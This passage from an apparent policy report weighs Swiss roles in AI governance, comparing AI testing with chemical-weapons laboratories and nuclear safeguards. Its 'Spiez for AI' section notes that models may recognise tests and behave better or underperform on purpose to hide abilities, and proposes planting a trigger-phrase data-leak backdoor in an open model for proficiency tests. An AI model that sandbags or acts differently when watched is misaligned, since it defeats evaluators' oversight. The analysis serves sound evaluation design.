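Andrey wants the Geneva summit to produce an international basis for dealing with extreme AI risks, comparable to those for nuclear energy, large banks and dangerous chemicals. He also wants independent testing, for which he proposes a Swiss institute modelled on the country's chemical weapons laboratory. Both go well beyond the official programme. Andrey is a sponsor of the motion and his column is advocacy, so his report that ministers now have an "appetite" for the idea calls for some caution.

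#### What earlier summits delivered

| Summit | Main result | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and the start of the International AI Safety Report | Both signed the declaration |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks | American companies and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined |
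| Paris, February 2025 | A declaration on inclusive AI, and very large investment pledges | China signed, the United States refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A broad, voluntary declaration | Both endorsed it |

UVEK and EDA rank Seoul as the most modest of the first three summits and note that Bletchley Park and Paris attracted far more attention. Yet Seoul produced the only result in the table that asked developers to do something specific. The promise was voluntary and companies wrote their own thresholds, but outsiders could check whether a framework existed. A modest summit of ministers in Geneva could therefore matter as much as a grand one, but it would need a short list of requests that outsiders can see companies or governments meet or fail to meet.

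The focus of the series also shifted from risks to opportunities at the Paris summit, as UVEK and EDA observe. This was largely the hosts' doing, since each government chose a theme that suited its own industry and politics. Britain put frontier risks on the agenda of a meeting that China attended, and France took them off fifteen months later. This is the clearest evidence that hosting gives a state valuable control over the agenda.

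### A narrow treaty on extreme risks

On 6 July 2026, the first day of the UN Dialogue, four organisations launched a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks in Geneva. They were ICT4Peace, the Strategic Foresight Group, the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The compact, which is not an agreement between governments, aims to identify the few dangers that no state can manage alone. Its sponsors take these to be loss of human control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm.

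Daniel Stauffacher, the former Swiss ambassador who founded ICT4Peace, has built the most detailed Swiss proposal around that list. He believes international efforts fail because they try to govern "AI" as a whole, and he divides the subject into three layers.

1. **A binding core.** A treaty would cover only the extreme risks above. It would apply to models that took between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP to train and that can also do much more than earlier models.
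2. **Voluntary technical cooperation.** States and developers would share methods of evaluation, formats for reporting incidents, and standards for documenting models. Stauffacher expects them to join because incompatible rules are expensive.
3. **National discretion.** Each state would decide everything else, including rules on content, data, public purchasing and industrial policy.

Stauffacher's proposal follows the example of banking regulation. After the crash of 2008, governments agreed on stricter standards for banks whose collapse would endanger the whole financial system, and left most other supervision to each country. Regulators identify those banks by combining measurements, such as size, with judgement about how hard a bank would be to replace. Stauffacher wants to combine a compute threshold with capability tests in the same way, because a fixed threshold goes out of date as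 developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

The treaty's threshold is high. The lower figure is California's cutoff for frontier models, which even Mistral and Cohere had apparently not crossed by mid-2026, and the upper figure is ten times that. The treaty would therefore apply almost entirely to American and Chinese companies, and most states could sign it without giving anything up.

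Stauffacher sees this narrowness as an advantage because rivals should find it easier to accept identical obligations for American, Chinese and European models. But a limit on the largest training runs, even if it applied to every country, would constrain the United States most because it has the most compute, and American negotiators would notice this immediately.

The proposal includes a second bargain. Most countries worry less about how to govern frontier AI than about whether they will have access to it, and Stauffacher thinks they will reject any treaty that looks like rich states denying others technology that they themselves have. He would therefore pair the restrictions with help adapting open models, shared regional computers, and public funding for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promised countries peaceful technology in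 return for limits on weapons, though Stauffacher concedes that many poorer countries think this promise has been poorly kept.

The banking comparison is weakest on politics. The United States and Britain helped lead the reforms after 2008 because the crash had started in their banks and cost them a great deal. Stauffacher proposes that governments negotiate the AI treaty through the UN Dialogue and that the UN's scientific panel review the threshold. The United States voted against that panel. The panel's mandate excludes military matters, so it could not easily advise on the military misuse that the treaty is meant to cover. Stauffacher's middle layer has a better chance, because technical bodies can start on common incident formats without waiting for a treaty or US approval.

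### Washington and Beijing talk at home

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement, and no second round followed before President Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks may have helped prepare this agreement, but the two governments reached it only when their leaders met.

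In 2026 the two governments returned to the subject without involving a third country. Donald Trump visited Beijing in May. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York, as The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, and on 26 September the two sides announced an agreement to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents.

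*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts side by side, and they are nearly identical. The American text has the next exchange happening "by November 2026", and the Chinese text "in November 2026". They also use different names for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and that the White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese text still uses the term AI.

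A near-accident may have helped bring about the new channel between the US and China. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks, recounts a CNN report from 18 September. During the conflict with Iran that spring, an American military analyst had used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces had started an operation to board it when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped them. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has publicly linked the episode to the new channel. The talks in New York began two days after the story appeared, but that left very little time to plan them in response.

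The channel still lacks its most important parts, including a publicly settled definition of a serious incident. Huxiu describes a Chinese worry that Washington would set that threshold alone. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. A Chinese state-media commentary, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, expected the November round to work on how to classify risks, what each side must report, and how quickly.

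#### What happened in November

Huxiu expected the round to take place in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said before the meeting that it would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

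The presidents did discuss AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human. This is broader than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, since Bessent did not define a major operation or explain how either side would check the other. The title of another account, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), does not specify the guardrails.

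It is unclear whether officials held the separate round they had promised. Bessent's account of Shenzhen covers what the presidents agreed and does not mention a meeting of experts. Writing in Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described the next dialogue as planned for that month (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). Abiri argued that a channel for incidents helps only once something has gone wrong, and that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful model. If the officials did meet in November, they had published no definition of a serious incident by the time of the article.

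The talks have continued despite considerable friction. Huxiu reports that on 8 September American authorities accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American models, and that the Chinese delegation still came to New York. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on AI chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The American side keeps chip controls off the agenda, which makes it easier to meet but leaves the central dispute unaddressed.

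### What a host can still add

The record of 2026 suggests that rivals can negotiate without a neutral host. The most consequential promises on AI that year came from the United States and China, which met in Beijing, New York, Washington and Shenzhen. An incident channel in particular works better without an intermediary, because a warning about an escaped model or a mistaken military alert has to arrive within minutes, and neither side would want a third government to learn about its accident. A host also cannot make the two sides agree. Geneva provided good facilities and a discreet setting for the 2024 talks, but they ended without a joint statement.

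The trade talks that now include the AI dialogue, however, began in third countries. In spring 2025, American tariffs on most Chinese goods reached 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods reached 125%. Neither government wanted to be seen sending officials to the other's capital, so Scott Bessent and He Lifeng met in Geneva that May and agreed to cut most of the new tariffs for 90 days. They held their next rounds in London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. The two presidents began visiting each other only after relations had improved.

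A third country was useful at the start, when visiting the other side would have looked like surrender. The choice of cities depended little on neutrality, since Britain, Sweden and Spain all belong to NATO. Switzerland offered a quick, discreet meeting in a place where the United States and China already had large diplomatic missions. Several other states could do the same, so hosting such talks gives Switzerland little leverage.

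Continuity is a stronger argument for a host. Biden's White House and State Department ran the Geneva talks of 2024, which did not continue after his administration. The Treasury runs their successor, which depends on a personal relationship. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A summit series or a UN body does not end when one government changes. But Paris showed that a series can drop its original subject while keeping its name, so continuity is most valuable when a permanent staff maintains the same technical work between meetings.

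Other states' interests also get little attention when two powers talk alone. An AI system that escapes from an American or Chinese laboratory would not stay in those two countries, yet nothing in the September texts obliges either government to warn anyone else. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that more countries should have a voice in the discussion. Beijing often makes this argument, which suits it because it expects more support at the UN than Washington does. The problem is still real, and the Geneva summit could partly address it by asking both powers to pass warnings on to any country at risk.

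A host could probably help the two powers most by offering a definition of a serious incident. They have agreed to report such incidents but have not publicly agreed on what counts as one, and each has reason to distrust the other's wording. A working group including American and Chinese engineers could meet under the summit's name to draft a severity scale and a standard report form. Both governments could then use these in their own channel without signing anything in Geneva. This would fit Stauffacher's middle layer and the Swiss respondents' wish for practical tools, and it would cost far less than a treaty conference. There is no sign so far that either government has asked for this.

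Demand for a host may also change quickly. The tariff truce between the United States and China runs until 10 January 2027, and AsiaOne expected its future to depend on a meeting between Trump and Xi in Miami in mid-December. If the truce holds, the two governments can keep discussing AI in their own countries. If it collapses, the AI dialogue could collapse too, because the same officials run both. A summit in Geneva five months later would then be one of the few places where the two sides could meet without either having to request a meeting.

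## Chemical weapons: the Swiss and Finnish laboratories

Institutes in Singapore, Japan and Kenya had no established way to settle their disagreements when they marked the same AI model's answers. Chemists who test for banned weapons have had one since the late 1990s. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the production and use of chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that its members comply. The OPCW has its own laboratory but relies on national laboratories for the analyses that governments are most likely to dispute. Two of these, Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland and VERIFIN in Finland, belong to small states that no one has ever suspected of wanting chemical weapons for a war with any party to such a dispute.

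### From the sampling site to the laboratory

A government accused of using poison gas will look for a weak point in the evidence. Stefan Mogl of Spiez Laboratory told Swissinfo that someone can always call a sample dubious unless inspectors can prove that nobody else had access to it. The United Nations (2013) described how a mission to Syria used the OPCW's procedure to guard against such challenges.

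1. Inspectors record and witness the taking of each sample, seal it, and keep it with them until they hand it over.
2. Staff at the OPCW's laboratory check that the seals are intact, break them, and divide each sample into matching portions.
3. They add blanks, which contain no suspect chemical, and controls, which contain a chemical that the staff put there themselves.
4. They reseal everything and send it to designated laboratories in different countries, with a receipt for each handover.
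5. Each laboratory reports separately to the investigators, who compare the results.

The main instrument is a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph separates the chemicals in a mixture so that they come out one after another. The spectrometer breaks each chemical into fragments and records their masses, which form a pattern much like a fingerprint. Software then searches for that pattern in a reference database, which held validated data on more than 5,000 chemicals by 2014.

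Forman and Gregg (2014), in *Chemical Analysis in Verification*, describe two nerve agents that differ only in the arrangement of a few carbon atoms. Their largest peaks are identical, but the small ones differ enough for the software to match each agent to the right reference, with a score of 97 out of 100. When inspectors visit a factory, the software can also hide every chemical not in the database, which protects the company's trade secrets.

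Blood and urine are harder to analyse than soil. Forman and Gregg put the usual concentration of relevant chemicals in soil or on metal above one part per million, which is high enough for a chemist to search without knowing what to look for. In blood it is below five parts per billion, so the chemist has to choose a target in advance.

### How a laboratory earns its place

Any laboratory in a member state can apply for designation. According to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, a laboratory needs outside accreditation and must pass regular proficiency tests, which are separate for environmental and biomedical samples. In an environmental test, each participant receives two sets of material. Each set contains a sample to analyse, a blank of similar material, and a control, according to a presentation by Atas. A scientist at Britain's defence laboratory says in WiredGov's *A quarter century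 of chemical weapons prevention* that teams have 15 days from opening the samples to report their results, and work weekends to meet the deadline.

The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) sets out how a laboratory keeps its designation. It normally has to take a test at least once every calendar year, and its last three grades must be three A's, or two A's and a B. If a laboratory falls short, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples.

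In March 2026 the list for environmental samples had 29 laboratories in 24 countries. China, India, Russia, South Korea and the United States had two each. Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Finland, France, Germany, Iran, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Pakistan, Poland, Romania, Singapore, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom had one each. Four of the 29 were suspended. Judging by the published grades, these were one of the Indian laboratories and those of Japan, Poland and Romania. Spiez and VERIFIN had received nothing below an A since 2023.

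The OPCW does not require a designated laboratory's country to be neutral. Russia, Iran and the United States all have designated laboratories, and many of these belong to armed forces. Small states matter because their laboratories help the OPCW leave out the parties to a dispute and still have good ones to choose from. Four of the 24 countries have fewer than ten million people: Finland, Norway, Singapore and Switzerland.

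### Finland's head start

Finland began a research project on detecting chemical weapons in 1973, twenty years before governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. Armies did most such research at the time and had little reason to publish it. The University of Helsinki describes the Finnish project as the first of its kind outside the military, and its results were public from the start.

Between 1977 and 1994 the project produced 22 volumes of methods and reference data, which diplomats and chemists came to call the Blue Books. According to VERIFIN's *Blue Book*, the Finns published them at the disarmament conference in Geneva while governments were negotiating the treaty. In 1988 they started a computer database of the relevant chemicals, which later became an official reference for verification.

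The project became a permanent institute, VERIFIN, in 1994. It is part of the University of Helsinki's chemistry department, and Finland's foreign ministry pays most of its costs. In November 1998, VERIFIN became one of the first laboratories designated by the OPCW, according to OPCW's *SAB Chair Foreword to VERIFN Workshop on Analysis of Chemical Warfare Agents*. The latest edition of the Blue Book came out in 2023.

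Finland needed no one's permission to do this work. It is hard to say how much the manuals influenced the treaty, but by the end of the talks, negotiators who doubted that inspectors could detect violations could consult about fifteen years of published methods.

Spiez Laboratory, part of the Swiss defence ministry's civil protection office, took a different route, through fieldwork. Its *Samples from all over the world* lists the laboratory's missions, starting with UN investigations in Iran between 1984 and 1988, after reports that Iraq was using chemical weapons there. It later worked in Iraq, Albania and Burma. Its chemical weapons laboratory has been accredited since January 1993, according to Spiez Laboratory's *Testing laboratory for the analysis of samples for chemical warfare agents* (2014). Swissinfo reports that Spiez got the best score of 19 participants in a 2015 proficiency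 test.

### Ghouta, August 2013

In the early hours of 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of opposition-held suburbs around Damascus. Estimates of the death toll run as high as 1,400. A UN team with experts from the OPCW and the World Health Organization was already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations, and Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told it to go to Ghouta first.

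The team worked during daily five-hour ceasefires and spent seven and a half hours in the affected suburbs. A sniper fired on its convoy on the first visit. The team collected 30 environmental samples, including soil, rocket fragments, bedding and wipes from floors. Local medical staff drew blood from 34 survivors while inspectors watched. The inspectors flew the samples to Rotterdam and handed them to the OPCW's laboratory in front of Syrian representatives.

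The OPCW sent the environmental samples to two designated laboratories and the blood and urine to another two. According to Forman and Gregg's timeline, the samples went out on 2 and 4 September, and all four laboratories had returned preliminary results by 10 September.

| Samples | Number | One laboratory | The other laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental, Moadamiyah | 13 | Sarin in none | Sarin in none |
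| Environmental, Zamalka and Ein Tarma | 17 | Sarin in 10 | Sarin in all 17 |
| Blood | 34 | 29 positive | 31 positive |
| Urine | 15 | Results pending | 14 positive |

The two environmental laboratories disagreed on whether seven samples from Zamalka and Ein Tarma contained sarin, but in all seven the laboratory that did not detect it found chemicals that form when sarin breaks down or is produced. The results from Moadamiyah, the third suburb, were much weaker. The laboratories found only these related chemicals there, in five of the 13 samples, and agreed on just one of the five. The case for sarin in Moadamiyah therefore depended mainly on the survivors. One laboratory found signs of exposure in all 15 of their blood samples, and the other in 14.

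Both environmental laboratories handled the decoys correctly. They reported nothing in the clean solvents and wipes, and they found the chemical that OPCW staff had added to a soil sample. Contaminated equipment would probably have caused false detections in the clean samples, and a careless analysis would probably have missed the added chemical.

The OPCW does not disclose which laboratories work on a case, and the UN identified the four only by number, but some of the names became public. In October 2013, Finland's foreign minister announced in *VERIFIN at forty* (Tuomioja, 2013) that VERIFIN was one of the four that had analysed the mission's samples. Spiez lists the investigation among its own work. In its final report on all the Syrian incidents, *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (United Nations, 2013), the team thanked laboratories in Finland, Germany,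 Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands.

The team's mandate was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, not who had used them. But the inspectors published the compass bearings of two rockets' flight paths, which let others trace those paths on a map. In January 2018 The Jordan Times reported on tests for a separate inquiry by the UN and the OPCW, which compared samples from Ghouta with samples from a later attack and with Syria's declared stockpile. Independent experts called the matches the strongest scientific evidence so far that the Syrian government was responsible for Ghouta.

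The laboratories' findings came slightly too late to have much political effect. Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons on 14 September, under the threat of American air strikes, and Syria joined the Convention the same day. The UN published the results two days later. They made it very hard to deny that there had been a sarin attack, but the pressure to disarm came from the great powers.

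### Salisbury and the attack on the laboratories

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed, and blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Britain also asked the OPCW to check the identification. On 12 April the OPCW reported that its designated laboratories had confirmed it.

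Two days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Moscow had confidential information from Spiez. PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent* recounts his claim that the samples contained BZ, an agent that had been in American and British arsenals but never developed by the Soviet Union. The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact* points out two errors: BZ disorients people and is not a nerve agent, and the Soviet Union had its own variant.

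The OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, gave the explanation on 18 April in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). The chemical behind the claim was a precursor of BZ that OPCW staff had put in the control sample to test the laboratories. Both laboratories that received the sample had correctly found and reported the precursor, which had nothing to do with Salisbury.

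Lavrov had turned a quality check into an accusation, and the OPCW's secrecy made this easier. The OPCW withholds the laboratories' full reports even from its members to protect the identity of those involved, so nobody outside could look up the passage. Spiez could not defend itself either, as its spokesman told Russian media that its OPCW contract did not allow it to confirm or deny anything.

That left diplomats to reply. Olivieri Lozano (2018), in *Statement by Nadine Olivieri Lozano Deputy Permanent Representative of Switzerland*, told the OPCW's council that, whether or not Spiez had taken part, it would never have written the words that Lavrov claimed to quote. Olivieri Lozano also said that Russia had "legitimate questions to answer" about Novichok. The Swiss government thus took a position on the dispute while its laboratory had to stay silent, and a suspicious listener in Moscow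 may not have distinguished between the two.

By then Russian intelligence had already tried to hack into the OPCW. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted* records that Dutch military intelligence broke up the operation on 13 April, the day before Lavrov spoke. According to an American indictment, summarised in the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, travelled to The Hague on diplomatic passports and parked a rental car next to the OPCW with Wi-Fi hacking equipment in the boot. The indictment also alleges that they intended to go on to Spiez, though no court has tested these charges.

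When the Dutch government disclosed the affair in October 2018, OPCW (2018) noted that the Netherlands, as host, is responsible for protecting its headquarters. A state that takes on this work needs capable counter-intelligence as well as chemists. Counter-intelligence would matter even more for AI, because a thief could steal the model itself.

### A Spiez for AI?

In November 2026, Andrey called for Switzerland's existing National Test Institute for Cybersecurity (NTC) to become for AI what Spiez is for chemical agents. Developers now largely test their own models, and Andrey wants the NTC's findings to count internationally. The NTC, a non-profit institute in Zug, looks for security flaws in digital products, which is very different from testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. BACS's *Bericht zur Umsetzung der Nationalen Cyberstrategie 2025*, a progress report from the federal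 cybersecurity office, mentions that the NTC ran various technical tests in 2025.

Swiss politicians are interested in AI testing for domestic reasons too. Netzwoche's *Nationalrat fordert Massnahmen gegen sexualisierte KI-Deepfakes* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the National Council, the lower house, called for a law obliging AI providers to stop their models from producing sexualised deepfakes at will, and for a body to check them. A test for such deepfakes is much easier to design, since a person can look at the picture.

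Andrey's comparison has a problem at the first step of an analysis. A chemist who suspects sarin compares the sample with a known reference pattern, and chemists in Beijing and Bern use the same one. Nobody has a reference pattern for a dangerous model. A tester can prove that two copies of a model are identical by comparing a short code computed from each file, but this only identifies the model. Testers usually need to know what the model can do, and the answer depends on the prompts, the tools and the tester's skill. Even the definition of harm can vary, as Singapore's partners found in the joint tests.

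Chemistry is less orderly than this contrast implies. The agent used in Salisbury was not in the OPCW's reference database, and Üzümcü proposed adding it only after the attack. A blood test finds only what the chemist chose to look for, much as a test of a model's biological knowledge will miss its skill at fraud. But a new chemical doesn't change once chemists have identified it, while better prompting or new tools can bring out abilities in an old model that its first testers missed.

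The second step is to obtain the sample. Inspectors can divide a bag of soil and send the portions to two countries, and the soil's owner loses nothing of value. A developer that sent out its model's weights would be giving away its main asset, so testers usually reach a closed model over a connection that the developer controls. They have to trust that the model they are testing is the one the public will get. Open-weight models are an exception, because the NTC could download one and send identical copies to a dozen laboratories.

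The third and most awkward difference is that recent AI models often recognise a test, perhaps because the company in the scenario has an invented name or the files are too tidy. Some remark on it in their reasoning. Sarin behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a cellar in Zamalka, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, or answer badly on purpose to hide an ability.

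This undermines the method that made the Ghouta results convincing. Two chemistry laboratories that independently find sarin are unlikely to have made the same mistake, but two AI laboratories that use similar scenarios will get the same wrong result if the model detects that both are tests. Repeating the tests would not help. Hidden controls would not solve this either, because they catch careless testers, and here the testers may have done everything correctly.

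Testers can partly remedy this problem by building scenarios from records of real use, examining the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised the test, or comparing its behaviour in the test with its behaviour after release. All of these methods require the developer to hand over more than a connection to the model, such as user logs or the weights.

### Who can make a developer open the door?

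Spiez analyses the samples the OPCW sends it and has never had the power to demand one. The OPCW's inspectors get in because governments agreed to inspections when they joined the Convention. Andrey's proposal includes the laboratory but no equivalent of the OPCW. Syria, which was not yet a member in the spring of 2013, shows how much that matters. It had asked for an investigation itself but then argued with the UN about the terms. The team assembled in early April, and an advance party waited in Cyprus for five weeks. The inspectors did not reach Damascus until 18 August.

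The European Commission relies instead on legal powers and a large market. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand a developer's documents, require access to a model for evaluation, and appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have a strong reason to comply because the EU has about 450 million people. A Swiss law with the same wording would apply to nine million, and some companies might prefer to leave.

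Compulsion has drawbacks, though. American and Chinese officials can dismiss a finding from Brussels as the work of a regulator with industrial interests of its own. The Commission could appoint Swiss experts, but they would then be working for that regulator. An invited tester looks more impartial to a government, and a developer may speak more freely to someone who cannot fine it. However, the developer also decides which model the tester sees and for how long, and may not invite the tester back after it publishes an embarrassing result.

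For now, Finland in 1973 is probably a better example for the NTC than Spiez in 2013. The institute could publish methods for testing open-weight models without waiting for a treaty or anyone's consent. It could also copy the OPCW's proficiency tests. Its staff would train a hidden fault into one copy of an open model, for example making it leak data when a certain phrase appears, and send it to several laboratories along with a clean copy. Each laboratory would have to identify the faulty copy and say what was wrong with it. Because the organisers planted the fault, they would know the right answer, unlike testers of ordinary models. Chinese laboratories could take part as easily as British ones, since nobody would have to hand over a secret model.

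## Nuclear safeguards and Norway's experiment in warhead inspection

Nuclear inspectors usually have to show that nothing is missing from a country's stock of uranium and plutonium, whereas a laboratory such as Spiez or VERIFIN has to show that a chemical is present in a sample. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957, developed a method closer to auditing than to chemistry, and proposals to limit AI by counting chips are often modeled on that method. The IAEA does not routinely inspect warheads, but Norwegian and British scientists have spent years studying whether a country without nuclear weapons could inspect them.

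### How the IAEA counts nuclear material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, the IAEA's checks that nobody is diverting material from reactors and laboratories to make a bomb.

A state starts by declaring all its nuclear material and sending the IAEA the design of every plant that handles it. The operators then keep books. They divide each plant into zones, record what enters and leaves each zone, and stop about once a year to measure what is there. The important figure is the gap between the books and the measurement:

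material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

IAEA inspectors compare a facility's accounting records with the state's reports, count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and measure their radiation. They also send samples to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. If a seal is unbroken, they usually don't need to measure the contents again.

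The gap is rarely zero, because scales are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. The IAEA therefore needs a threshold for how much missing material matters, which it calls a significant quantity. This is roughly the amount at which it can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive.

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
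| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

These figures allow for losses during manufacture, so they are larger than the smallest amounts that could explode. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) quotes the physicist Ed Lyman, who says the term is commonly understood to mean about enough material for one bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki. The IAEA bases its detection deadlines on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. It aims to notice missing separated plutonium within about a month and missing low-enriched uranium within a year.

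Accounting works well for objects that inspectors can count and less well for powders and liquids. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%. The uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so an operator could remove enough for several bombs while the accounts still looked normal. Inspectors have to make up for this with seals, cameras and frequent visits.

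### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly with giant electromagnets, a method American engineers had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had not visited before the war.

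The IAEA's accounts of the material Iraq declared had been largely correct, but it had made the mistake of checking only that material. In 1992 its board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites, and told states to report new plants before building them. The IAEA also began to use satellite images and intelligence from member governments, and to wipe surfaces for microscopic uranium particles, which are very hard to clean away. In 1997 it adopted a model for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that sign one must report related activities, such as making centrifuges, and let inspectors visit many more places, often with only 24 hours' notice.

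Governments can still refuse inspections. When the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea in 1993, the country kept the inspectors out and announced that it would leave the NPT.

The five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) accept much less. They volunteer facilities for safeguards, and their weapons programmes stay outside the system. For 2024 the IAEA could report only that material in "selected facilities" in these states had stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards under the agreed rules, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

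### What Ireland, Austria and Sweden supplied

The idea behind the NPT came from Ireland. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed at the UN in 1958 that governments should stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. He withdrew his first draft for lack of support, but Ireland returned with a new one each year. The Soviet Union abstained on the 1959 version and the United States on the 1960 version. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted the next version. It called for an agreement on what became the core terms of the NPT: nuclear powers would not hand over their weapons or the information needed to make them, and other states would not acquire them.

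Small states such as Ireland could put this on the agenda without anyone's permission, but they could not set the treaty's terms. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the drafts that became the treaty. UNIDIR's *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how both countries came to see the spread of nuclear weapons as an urgent problem after France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. Many states without nuclear weapons wanted an explicit promise of disarmament in return, but they got only a promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith".

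Austria became the IAEA's host two years after the occupying powers had left, when Vienna was a capital where both blocs could work. The treaty organisation that monitors nuclear tests later moved into the same complex. Sweden provided two directors general in a row, the physicist Sigvard Eklund from 1961 to 1981 and the former foreign minister Hans Blix from 1981 to 1997. Although Eklund came from a neutral country, the Soviet Union opposed his appointment and came to accept him only once he was in office. Neither the agency's location nor its directors' nationality gave inspectors any extra right to enter a building, since those rights come from treaties.

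### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

If a nuclear power promises to dismantle a warhead, other countries will want proof. An inspector who looked closely enough to be certain would learn how to build one. The NPT forbids nuclear powers to help other members build nuclear weapons and forbids those members to seek such help, so a careless inspection could put both sides in breach.

Scientists from four Norwegian laboratories and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment began working on this problem in 2007, with VERTIC, a non-profit that specialises in verification, as an observer. According to *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010), no nuclear-weapon state had ever attempted such research with a state that had no nuclear weapons.

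The exercise involved two invented countries. "Torland" had ten nuclear bombs of a type called Odin and had invited inspectors from "Luvania", which had none, to watch it dismantle one of them. Norway played Torland and Britain played Luvania, reversing their real roles, so the hosts had no real weapon secrets to give away and each side experienced the other's difficulties. The exercise took place in Norway, at a mock weapons complex built by the planners. The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive material used in medicine and industry, in place of plutonium.

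After a visit in December 2008 to negotiate the rules, the inspectors returned in June 2009 to follow the dismantling.

1. They swept the rooms with gamma and neutron detectors to make sure that nobody had hidden radioactive material there, and then sealed places through which someone could have removed any.
2. The hosts brought in the bomb in a closed container, and a special detector confirmed that its radiation matched Torland's declaration.
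3. The hosts took the bomb apart out of sight. The inspectors controlled the exits and checked every person and piece of equipment that passed through.
4. The parts came out in closed containers. The special detector had to confirm the declared material in one of them, and ordinary detectors had to find no radiation in the others.
5. The inspectors sealed the container with the core and followed it to a monitored store.

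If the core went in, only one container came out radioactive, and a final sweep found nothing left behind, the core was very probably in that container. The inspectors could conclude this without seeing the core.

#### A detector with two lights

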